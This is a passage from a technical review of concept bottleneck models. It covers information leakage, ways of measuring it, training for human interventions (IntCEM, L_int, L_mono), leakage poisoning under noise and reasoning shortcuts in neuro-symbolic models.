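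A larger λ therefore reduces leakage only up to a point. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. A heavier penalty on concept errors makes the encoder less likely to give crows a probability of 0.3 for black wings, but it does much less to prevent a probability of 0.91.

More expressive representations leave even more room for leakage. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability. The concept loss applies only to the probability, so the vectors can encode any other information that helps predict the label. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's label accuracy almost unchanged.

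Developers often replace some predicted concepts with their true values during training so that these models respond better to corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that, after such training, the vector matching a concept's true value carried more information about the label than the other vector on two of the five datasets. Choosing the correct vector can therefore improve the predicted label partly through this leaked information, so a successful intervention is weaker evidence that the model reasons with the concept.

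### What the measures can and cannot detect

Leakage can be severe in a model whose ordinary accuracy is perfect. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models that predicted every concept and every label correctly, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values. The model with λ = 0.1 still got every label right, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33% because its label predictor depended on information that the true concepts don't contain.

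Across eight dataset settings, CTL's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. That score measures how well small neural networks can predict the other concepts from each concept's representation. It varied widely across repeated runs on the same model, and it was well above zero even for independently trained models with hard values, which should not leak. The related Niche Impurity Score, which tests groups of representations, was also very high for these models.

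CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of values reveals. For example, two values might deviate slightly in the same direction for ravens and in opposite directions for crows, though neither deviation alone distinguishes the birds. Makonnen and colleagues' quantity would include such combinations, but it is harder to estimate. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another from both the true and predicted concepts, then compare the classifiers' errors. On artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

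All of these scores measure what information is present, which, as with probes, doesn't show that the model uses it. Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder, so any measure computed only from the encoder's soft values will find the same leakage in both. But only the sequential label predictor could have learned what small differences in those values mean, such as 0.91 versus 0.97, because the independent one was trained on the true concept values.

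### Remedies and what they remove

The simplest remedy is to use hard values with independent training. Rounding erases the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, and a label predictor trained on true values cannot learn a code hidden in the encoder's mistakes. This prevents the kind of leakage in the worked example but lowers accuracy, especially when the concept set is incomplete.

A large enough set of concepts can predict a label even if none of them has any meaning. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of four digits with random boundaries and treated the side of each boundary as a concept. With 100 of these meaningless hard concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, compared with 92% for soft versions. Researchers sometimes cite this experiment to say that hard concepts leak as well, but the 78% is not leakage as defined here, because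 the information is in the concepts' true values.

Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues try to preserve it by running the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each prediction and averaging the results. On the dataset described above, accuracy stayed near chance at 49.7%, so the distance from the line no longer revealed the label. On another dataset, where one label occurred mainly among points whose concept was ambiguous, averaging raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. This is still leakage by the mutual-information definition, because the uncertainty reveals something about the label that the true concept doesn't. The method therefore removes leakage through distance but keeps leakage through uncertainty, which some researchers would call benign.

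Sun and colleagues instead replace the trained label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. The score for a class is the sum of the predicted probabilities of its concepts. If ravens and crows both list black wings, the wing probability adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 can't help distinguish the two birds. This blocks one route for leakage. Sun and colleagues argue that it eliminates leakage, but the label loss still trains the encoder, so a concept unique to one class can become a signal for the class itself. For example, the encoder can learn to raise "thick beak" whenever it recognises a raven by any other sign. The concept annotations also depend on the label, because Sun and colleagues mark an image only with concepts listed for its class. A bird with black wings counts as lacking them if its class doesn't list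 them.

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty in their minimal concept bottleneck models. It pulls each representation towards a target that depends only on its concept, such as 3 for present and −3 for absent. Ravens and crows would both have wing values near 3, whatever their beaks looked like. The models also add random noise, which helps mask small differences.

To test this, they left some factors out of the concept set and measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares ordinary joint models with models that use the strongest version of the penalty.

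| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, penalised (%) | Label accuracy, ordinary (%) | Label accuracy, penalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple scenes | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, simple scenes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the simple scenes, the penalty appears to remove the leakage. The score falls to zero, and label accuracy also falls sharply, as expected when the concepts contain little information about the label. On the photographs, the penalty only reduces leakage, and on the bird photographs the reduction is within the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on more varied data.

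Their weakest penalty shows why a low leakage score needs checking against accuracy. On Shapes3D, it reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. Since the concepts alone seem to support an accuracy of only about 30%, the representation must still have carried a lot of extra information about the label. The score didn't detect this information because the score tracked the colours of the floor and wall, while the label was the object's shape.

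In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the mutual information between the input and the concept representation. This penalty is less selective, because a concept's true value is itself information about the input, so the concept and label losses have to preserve the useful information. For a soft, jointly trained model of the bird data, the penalty lowered the Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to 2.01 and the Niche Impurity Score from 66.25 to 62.32, while label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, both scores were higher, but the penalty still lowered the Oracle score from 16.29 to 13.26 and the Niche score from 78.39 to 72.80.

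These figures don't show that the leakage itself fell by as much. Both scores have the weaknesses that Parisini and colleagues identified. An independently trained model with hard values, which is designed not to leak, had a Niche Impurity Score of 65.15. By this measure the penalised soft model leaks less than that model, which is a reason to doubt the score. Galliamov and colleagues also report that the ordinary models sometimes retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful information.

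The models' responses to corrections provide better evidence. The penalised models improved steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the accuracy of ordinary soft joint models dipped partway through. This suggests that the penalty reduced harmful leakage, but some could remain even in a model that responds well to corrections.

### Whether the encoder uses the right part of the input

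A model may predict a concept from the wrong part of an image even if its representation of that concept carries no other information. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences a prediction. For wing pattern, the maps highlighted the entire bird, and for leg colour they missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

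Changing the image gives a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. A prediction respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect it. They test this in three ways:

- They search for the change outside the region that alters the predicted concept the most, even if the resulting image looks unnatural.
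- They compare the image with other real examples that have the same true value for the concept, and record the largest difference in the prediction.
- They cover the region of an unrelated concept and compare the effect with that of covering the relevant region.

The unnatural images in the search may exaggerate the problem. Comparing real examples avoids this, but two birds with black wings can differ in the wings themselves, so a difference in the prediction may not come from elsewhere in the image. Covering a region requires knowing where each concept is. Raman and colleagues found that many concept models don't respect locality, even on data without misleading correlations, because their encoders don't always distinguish clearly between concepts.

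The bird dataset makes this kind of failure especially easy. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to remove noise, giving every training photograph of a species the same attributes. An encoder could therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and output its attributes, which the label predictor would map back to the species. With hard values, such a model could have perfect concept accuracy and no leakage, even though the colour of the wings in the photograph played no special part in its answer.

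## Training concept models to respond to interventions

Under ordinary joint training, the label predictor never receives a corrected concept. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) argues that corrections sometimes fail to help because this training doesn't reward the model for responding well to them. Several newer objectives add such a reward. Like IIT, they change internal values during training and penalise wrong outputs, so a good response to corrections afterwards raises the same question about what the model does when nobody intervenes.

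### Random corrections

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced the simplest method, called RandInt. During training, RandInt randomly replaces each predicted concept with its true value at a fixed probability, often 25%, and the model learns to predict the label from this mixture of predicted and true values. Raising the probability lowered label accuracy slightly but greatly improved the response to corrections.

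The probability also determines which mixtures of corrected and uncorrected concepts the label predictor learns from. If RandInt selects each of the 112 bird concepts for correction independently, it corrects 28 on average and nearly always between 14 and 42. Runs with no corrections, or with all 112, practically never occur.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead corrected a fixed number of randomly chosen concepts and averaged the loss over several draws, so training never sampled any other number of corrections. They used this method to train a module that predicts how concepts vary together, and added it to a model already trained on the bird data. Averaged over all numbers of corrections, label accuracy was 95.5% for the original model, 96.8% with the module, and 97.0% when the module's training included corrections. Most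 of the gain therefore came from adding the module rather than from training it on corrections.

### A learned order of corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues see two weaknesses in RandInt. It gives a wrong label the same penalty whether the model has received two corrections or twenty, and it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected. Their alternative, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), also learns a policy for choosing which concept to ask about next.

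Each training step starts by correcting every concept with a probability of 25%. The program then draws a number T of further corrections, at most six, and the policy chooses them one at a time. With CE for cross-entropy, the label loss is

L_pred = [ CE(before the T corrections) + γᵀ · CE(after them) ] / (1 + γᵀ)

In most experiments γ is 1.1, so a mistake made after six more corrections counts about 1.77 times as much. Another term trains the policy to imitate an oracle that is given the true label and always picks the concept whose correction would most increase that label's probability. The last term in the objective is the usual concept loss.

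On the bird data, IntCEM was 78.0% accurate without corrections, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model, but its accuracy rose faster as the researchers corrected concepts at random. Training uses short sequences of corrections that the policy tends to select, starting with about a quarter of the concepts already corrected. It therefore rarely covers runs with almost none or almost all of the concepts corrected, or the order in which a particular person might correct them.

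Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in IntCEM than in the models they compared it with. In this kind of model, information leaked into a concept's vectors remains after a correction and can still help the label predictor. They suggest that IntCEM's training may encourage this and that the leakage may be healthy. A model can therefore respond better to corrections while leaking more.

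Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that neither RandInt nor IntCEM uses one correction to update other concepts. If someone confirms that a bird has white wings, the model's prediction for a white belly stays the same. The researchers add a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction, which in some cases reduced by more than 70% the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy. A steep intervention curve can therefore reflect both better guesses about the uncorrected concepts and the label predictor's use of the corrected ones.

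### Fine-tuning an ordinary network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define intervenability as the average fall in label loss after a correction:

intervenability = E[ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ]

Here ĉ is the list of predicted concepts, and c′ is the list after someone has corrected some of them, using a strategy to choose which ones. The strategy greatly affects how many corrections are needed. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) needed 43 random corrections to halve a bird classifier's error, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain predictions first.

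Laguna and colleagues extend the definition to ordinary networks, which have no concept layer to correct. They first train a probe q to read the concepts from the activations z of an intermediate layer. To make a correction, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe predict the corrected concepts from z′, and the second keeps z′ close to the original activations. The later layers then compute a label from z′. Fine-tuning trains only these later layers to give the right label after such edits, and it uses a single correction strategy throughout.

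On one set of chest x-rays, correcting the concepts did not help the original network, but after fine-tuning, corrections helped more than in a concept bottleneck model. The AUC-ROC for the label without corrections also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808. The earlier layers had not changed, and the probe read the concepts about as well as before, so the improvement came from how the later layers use the activations. Corrections may produce activations that no ordinary image produces, so fine-tuning could in principle create a pathway that the network uses only when activations are corrected. However, the better result without corrections suggests that fine-tuning also changed how the network processes ordinary images.

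Intervenability also differs from reliance on the concepts. Laguna and colleagues note that correct concept values should make little difference to a model whose activations already match the concepts almost perfectly. A model that uses only its concepts and predicts them all correctly has zero intervenability.

### The loss under full correction

The last objective comes from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. It is the label loss when every concept has its true value:

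L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

The expression g(x | C := c) is the concept encoder's output with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. Anything a correction doesn't overwrite, such as a side channel, still comes from the image. Training adds L_int, weighted by λ_int, to the usual joint loss. For a model with a single number per concept and no side channel, minimising L_int alone is the same as training the label predictor independently.

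L_int adds little compute, since it needs only one extra run of the label predictor. It covers the fully corrected state, and the ordinary label loss covers the uncorrected one. Neither covers the partial corrections in between, as Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. RandInt, IntCEM and L_int insert only true concept values, so none of them trains the model on a mistaken correction.

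### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses L_int to defend leakage. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to one cannot be very accurate. To be useful, it has to get the missing information from the image by some other route. On this view, it makes sense to control leakage rather than remove it, which would make the model impractical.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C̄ᵢ be the part of concept i's representation that a correction overwrites, and Rᵢ the residual part that it leaves alone, with R for all the residual parts together. Y is the label, X the input and C the true concepts. Ĉ stands for the full representations, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The conditions are

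Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means the residual part contains all the information in the image that helps predict the label beyond what the true concepts provide. Localization means the overwritten part supplies what the concept contributes. It cannot do this if the residual part already supplies the same information.

In the earlier example with four species, suppose black wings are the only concept and the model always predicts it correctly. If R records beak thickness, it provides the missing 1 bit, so sufficiency holds. Localization holds too, because the wing value adds 1 bit to beak thickness, the same amount that the true wing colour provides on its own. If R records the species instead, sufficiency still holds, but localization fails because the wing value adds nothing.

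Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency, provided that corrections leave R intact and the label predictor can represent the true probabilities. After full correction, the lowest possible average cross-entropy is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so it can lower the loss only by increasing the second. L_int therefore rewards the encoder for putting label information into R. Encoding beak thickness lowers the loss as much as encoding the species, since either one, together with the wing colour, identifies the bird.

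He expects training to produce localization too because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of several solutions that fit the data. In a corrected run, the label predictor is given the true wing colour. If it uses that value, the encoder only has to supply information about the beak; otherwise, the encoder also has to store the wing colour somewhere else. He argues that the first solution is simpler, so a heavy weight on L_int should lead training towards it.

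This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on what is simple for a particular network. The concept loss already trains the encoder to compute the wing colour, so storing a second copy may add little complexity. Features that identify a whole species may also be as easy to learn as features for whatever the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that no property of the representation can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the label predictor might not use the concepts. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that corrections can do harm even when the two conditions hold almost perfectly.

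He also questions the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable. The papers that make this claim rarely define interpretability measurably, so he considers many of their objections unfalsifiable. He therefore judges leaky models by the measures the field already uses: label accuracy, concept accuracy, the response to corrections and the label predictor's weights. He adds that when concepts are incomplete, even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

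It is fair to demand a testable definition, but the point about incomplete concepts rests on confusing the bird's species with the model's answer. A non-leaky model may often name the wrong species, but its concept values completely determine its answer, which isn't true of a leaky model. We can test for this difference without first settling what "interpretable" means.

### Experiments with incomplete bird concepts

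For the main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven of the 28 groups of bird attributes, leaving 22 of the 112 concepts. Correcting concepts in this reduced set did not improve some leaky models, including one with 500 free units beside the concepts, although corrections did improve them when he used all 112 concepts. Adding L_int made these models respond well to corrections on the reduced set.

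He also tried L_int on an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck. He chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and assigned one concept to each. In the corrected runs during training, he set these neurons to the true concept values. After training, the network's accuracy rose as he corrected more of the neurons. The neurons also followed their concepts in runs without corrections, with a mean concept ROC-AUC of 80.79%. Chance is 50%, and models trained to predict the concepts score about 94%.

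The model with 500 free units, trained with L_int, identified the right species in 73.31% of photographs, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. Its concept ROC-AUC was almost the same (93.65% compared with 93.90%), and it did better over the whole range of corrections.

Both models had linear label predictors, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the weights directly. For each species, he listed the five largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.31 entries on average, even though the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.45. Without L_int, the model with free units shared only 2.01 with the independent one. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the non-leaky one does, and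 asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

L_int had similar effects on the response to corrections in four further tasks. One of these used a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and about 20 images per class. For this task, he also tested models after randomly switching off 75% of the free units during training. He did this to stop the free units from memorising images and to push the label predictor towards the concepts, which suggests that he did not expect simplicity bias to be enough on such a small dataset.

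### Concept-based reasoning or a second route

The best reason to think that this training creates concept-based reasoning comes from the network without a concept loss. Its training used true concept values only by inserting them, and never directly rewarded the 22 neurons for predicting them. Even so, the neurons came to follow the concepts in ordinary runs. The label predictor probably learned weights suited to each neuron's concept from the corrected runs, and the ordinary label loss then trained the encoder to make the neurons match those concepts. The label loss could do this only if the label predictor also used those neurons in ordinary runs. Because the label predictor is linear, it applies the same weights in both kinds of run and cannot keep a separate computation for corrections.

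The result doesn't show how much the network relies on these neurons compared with the rest of the layer. It also doesn't show that a neuron responds to the right part of the bird, since its activation could still be based on the bird's species.

The shared weights are weaker evidence than they seem. In corrected runs, L_int trains the leaky model's concept weights on true concept values. The independent model's label predictor also learned from true concept values, so some similarity is to be expected. A list of the five largest weights also leaves out the combined effect of the others. If five concepts had weights of 1 and each of the 500 free units had a weight of 0.1, the concepts would fill the list, but the free units would have ten times as much weight in total. A small weight on a free unit can also have a large effect, because free units, unlike concept values, are not limited to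 the range from 0 to 1.

A model can also have a good intervention curve when most of its answers come from the free units. Suppose these units alone identify the species in 70 out of 100 photographs, by a margin that no concept value can overturn. In the other 30, they leave two species tied, and one concept decides between them. If the encoder predicts this concept correctly in 20 of the 30, the model is 90% accurate. Correcting the concepts raises its accuracy to 100%, even though the concepts don't affect 70 of the answers.

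The definition of benign leakage allows this kind of imbalance, because it sets no limit on how much of the label information can lie outside the concepts. A label that distinguishes eight equally common species carries 3 bits. If wing colour is the only concept and half the species have black wings, a model could meet both conditions exactly while getting 2 of those bits from elsewhere.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

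Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a measurement that separates these possibilities better than an intervention curve. They compare the model's normal answer with its answer when the side channel no longer depends on the input. For example, they can average over the side-channel values found in the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree:

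SIS = P( normal answer = answer without information from the side channel )

Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information about the label. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed. Penalizing disagreement between the two answers raised the score and improved the response to corrections.

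A linear model for judging whether a face is young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights were on side-channel neurons. With it, the largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair, and the total weight had also shifted substantially from the side channel to the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score for the model with 500 free units, but his accuracy figures suggest an upper limit. Without information from those units, the model would probably be no more accurate than the independent one, at 47.61%. Two sets of answers with accuracies of 73.31% and 47.61% must differ on at least 25.7% of photographs, so the score could be at most about 74%. A score near that limit would mean that the free units mainly fill in what the concepts leave out. A score of 10% would mean that nearly all the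 answers depend on them. With 1,000 test photographs, Hoeffding's margin of about 4.3 percentage points is narrow enough to tell these cases apart. (Debot and Marra give a margin of 2 points for that sample size, but their own formula yields 4.3.)

Even a low score would not show that the model ignores its concepts, because it may need both sources for almost every answer. In the example with four species, a model that combines wing colour with beak thickness will often change its answer without the beak information. Deliberately wrong concept values can test whether a model uses its concepts. If someone changes a raven's wing value from black to not black, this model should answer "sparrow", the other species with a thick beak. A model whose free units already identify the species, and whose label predictor relies on them, will still answer "raven". Ordinary corrections cannot reveal this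 difference, because the true concepts and the free units both identify the right species.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues found that IntCEM is more responsive to both helpful and adversarial interventions. This makes the model easier to mislead, but it also suggests that its concept values can override other information from the image. For models trained with L_int, a test with wrong concept values would need to check whether the model now predicts the species that fits both the altered concept and everything else in the photograph. A change to some other species would show only that the concept has an effect.

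## Partial corrections, changed data and mislearned concepts

Training with L_int, the label loss after full correction, doesn't cover partial corrections. But a person checking a bird photograph is unlikely to go through all 112 attributes. They might correct only the wing colour and the beak.

### When a true value makes the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the rise in average label loss after someone replaces predicted concepts with their true values. If S is the set of corrected concepts, R_S is the average loss after correcting them and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections, then

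harm(S) = R_S − R_∅

A correction is harmful if this number is positive. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some.

Espinosa Zarlenga argued that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the side channel supplies what the concepts leave out. The second, localization, is that each concept's own value supplies what that concept contributes. Verghese and colleagues later proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

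Their proof uses a small model in which a known concept C and an omitted factor U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is Y = C + 10U. The encoder predicts C wrongly in 1% of cases. The side channel Z is 0 if U equals the predicted concept and 1 otherwise. The label predictor compares Z with the predicted concept to recover U, then computes the label.

Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the label is 1, but the encoder predicts 0 for the concept. The side channel is then 0, because U matches the predicted value.

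| | Concept value | Side channel | Recovered U | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

Correcting the concept fixes the part of the answer that depends on C. But the side channel still holds a comparison with the old value, so the label predictor gets U wrong. The average squared error over all inputs rises from 0.01 to 1. With an error rate p and a factor b in place of 10, this increase is (b² − 1)p. Localization holds exactly in this model, and given C, the side channel supplies all but about 0.08 bits of the missing 1 bit. A smaller p brings sufficiency closer to exact, but a large enough b can still make the increase in error arbitrarily large.

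"Arbitrarily" describes the size of the errors, not their number. The model is wrong on 1% of inputs before the correction and on the same 1% afterwards, so its accuracy doesn't change. In a classifier with a single yes-or-no concept, a correction can lower accuracy by at most the concept's error rate, because it changes nothing on inputs where the model already predicted the concept correctly.

Verghese and colleagues suspect that corrections often do harm in practice because they create combinations of concept and side-channel values that ordinary inputs don't produce. Their example shows that a correction can do harm without creating such a combination. An ordinary input with C = 1 and U = 1 also gives a concept value of 1 and a side-channel value of 0, and 11 is the right answer for that input. The corrected state therefore occurs naturally, but for a different input, so a test for unnatural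 states would miss the problem.

With only one known concept, correcting it is a full correction, so the proof strictly applies only to harm after full correction, which L_int would penalise. Verghese and colleagues argue that the same harm can occur at any single step in a longer series of corrections, where L_int has no direct effect.

### Training on each step

Their remedy is the monotonic intervention loss, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that raises the label loss. For one photograph, let ℓ_S be the label loss after correcting the concepts in S, and let i be one more concept. Then

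L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S ∪ {i}} − ℓ_S) ]

If correcting the wing colour raises the loss on a photograph from 0.40 to 0.55, and then correcting the beak lowers it to 0.30, the wing correction has a penalty of 0.15 and the beak correction has none. Training samples a few such steps at a time. It chooses the number of concepts already corrected uniformly at random, then picks the concepts at random. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the predicted concepts, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

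Verghese and colleagues began with simulated data and five known concepts, so they could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harmful orders were more common when the label depended more on factors outside the concept set. L_int removed the harm after all five corrections but left some harm after partial corrections. L_mono alone was less effective after all five corrections. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

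The experiment on bird photographs used 80 sets of 50 concepts, chosen from the dataset's 312 attributes. Three models were trained on each set: one with neither loss, one with only L_int, and one with both. Each model also had 32 free units as a side channel. The concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders.

L_int lowered the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction now helped slightly. But 91.2% of the correction paths still passed through a harmful state before reaching the end. Adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4%. Label accuracy was between 77.9% and 78.2% for all three kinds of model.

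These percentages make the harm look worse than it was. Verghese and colleagues counted a path as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate state exceeded the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. The largest partial harm in each model, averaged across models, was 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. A rise of 0.0054 in cross-entropy lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, so most of these paths did little damage on average. But a correction can still greatly increase the loss on a few photographs when the average rises only slightly.

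### Whether L_mono improves the mechanism

L_mono could be teaching the model to use its concepts properly, or it could just be adding partial corrections to the kinds of intervention the model has learned to handle.

The design of the bird models somewhat supports the more favourable reading. Their label predictor is linear, so for a given photograph, correcting the wing colour adds the same amount to a species' score whichever other concepts someone has already corrected. The model can't learn a separate response to each of the 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, so it has to apply what it learns from a sample of steps to the rest.

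However, a model can also satisfy L_mono by ignoring its concepts. If the label predictor gave every concept a weight of zero, no correction would change the loss and no path would be harmful. L_int doesn't prevent this either if the side channel carries enough information about the label. The concepts may have had little influence in the bird models. After training with L_int, replacing all 50 predicted concepts with their true values lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, although the predictions were far from perfect. A lower rate of harm could therefore be partly due to the concepts having less influence. Testing the models with deliberately wrong concept values, or measuring the Sidechannel Independence Score described earlier, would help to show whether this happened.

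The evaluation also closely resembled the training. The photographs were new, but the corrections came in random order, as in training. Verghese and colleagues point out that people will choose which concepts to correct, so the states that arise in use may differ from those that L_mono samples. People will also make mistaken corrections, which neither the training nor the test included.

### Corrections on noisy images

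Networks trained with IIT responded poorly to interventions on some unfamiliar kinds of input, and concept models have a similar weakness. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of corrections when the images change after training.

Suppose a model's side channel records the thickness of a crow's beak, and specks of noise on the photograph distort this record. A person can still see that the wings are black and corrects that concept, but the label predictor still uses the distorted information about the beak. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It doesn't occur in a simple bottleneck model, with one number per concept and no side channel, once someone has corrected every concept, because the label predictor then receives the same zeros and ones as it would for a clean photograph.

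They trained several kinds of model on photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts, both on clean images and on images with scattered black and white specks. To make some of the concept sets incomplete, they kept only a quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts. Their standard for success, bounded intervenability, requires a model with some concepts corrected to be at least as accurate as the best classifier given only those concepts' true values. This is a modest requirement, because a model that fails it is less accurate than a classifier that ignores the image and uses only the corrections.

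Leakage was very useful on clean images. With the reduced set of bird concepts, a simple bottleneck model was 56.5% accurate, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with vectors, was 74.4% accurate. On noisy images, the concept embedding model was still much less accurate than on clean ones, even after full correction. IntCEM, whose training rewards good responses to corrections, was among the best models on clean images. But it often fell short of bounded intervenability on noisy images, so what it had learned about corrections transferred only partly.

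Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM, which lets information leak only when the concept prediction is confident. Each concept vector has a fixed part, the same for every image, and a residual part computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps about 92% of the residual when p is 0.99, about 53% when p is 0.9, and none when p is 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the distorted information has less influence there. Training also includes a label loss computed from only the true concepts and the fixed parts. This loss removes the side channel, which L_int leaves in place during full correction, so it rewards the model for getting as much as possible from the concepts themselves.

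MixCEM matched the concept embedding model's accuracy of 74.5% on clean bird photographs with the reduced concept set. On noisy animal photographs with few concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's and up to about 41% higher than IntCEM's. It usually met the standard of bounded intervenability, though not on the everyday objects, where the concept labels were unreliable. It resisted noise much less successfully without corrections. With specks on 5% of the pixels, its accuracy on the birds was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

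An older test changes the background instead of adding noise. In 2020, Koh and colleagues built a version of the bird dataset in which each species had its own kind of background during training but not at test time. Their bottleneck models made fewer mistakes on it than an ordinary network. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a reduced concept set, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM after every concept in that set was corrected. With the full concept set and no corrections, a model with fixed concept vectors did better than MixCEM.

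MixCEM's main weakness is that it relies on the encoder's confidence. If an image changes in a way that leaves the encoder confident, MixCEM keeps most of the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that a person can't correct a concept that the change has made unrecognisable, and that corrections on noisy images don't always restore the accuracy seen on clean ones.

### Right labels from swapped concepts

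The training data for these models included concept labels. Such labels are expensive, and some models learn their concepts from the final labels alone. In many neuro-symbolic models, for example, a network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules derive the label from them. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a model reaches the right labels using concepts whose meanings differ from the intended ones. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave an early systematic analysis of the problem, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys later work.

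Their running example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts:

| Scene | True values (pedestrian, red light) | Model's values (pedestrian, red light) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Stop |
| Red light only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Stop |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Stop |

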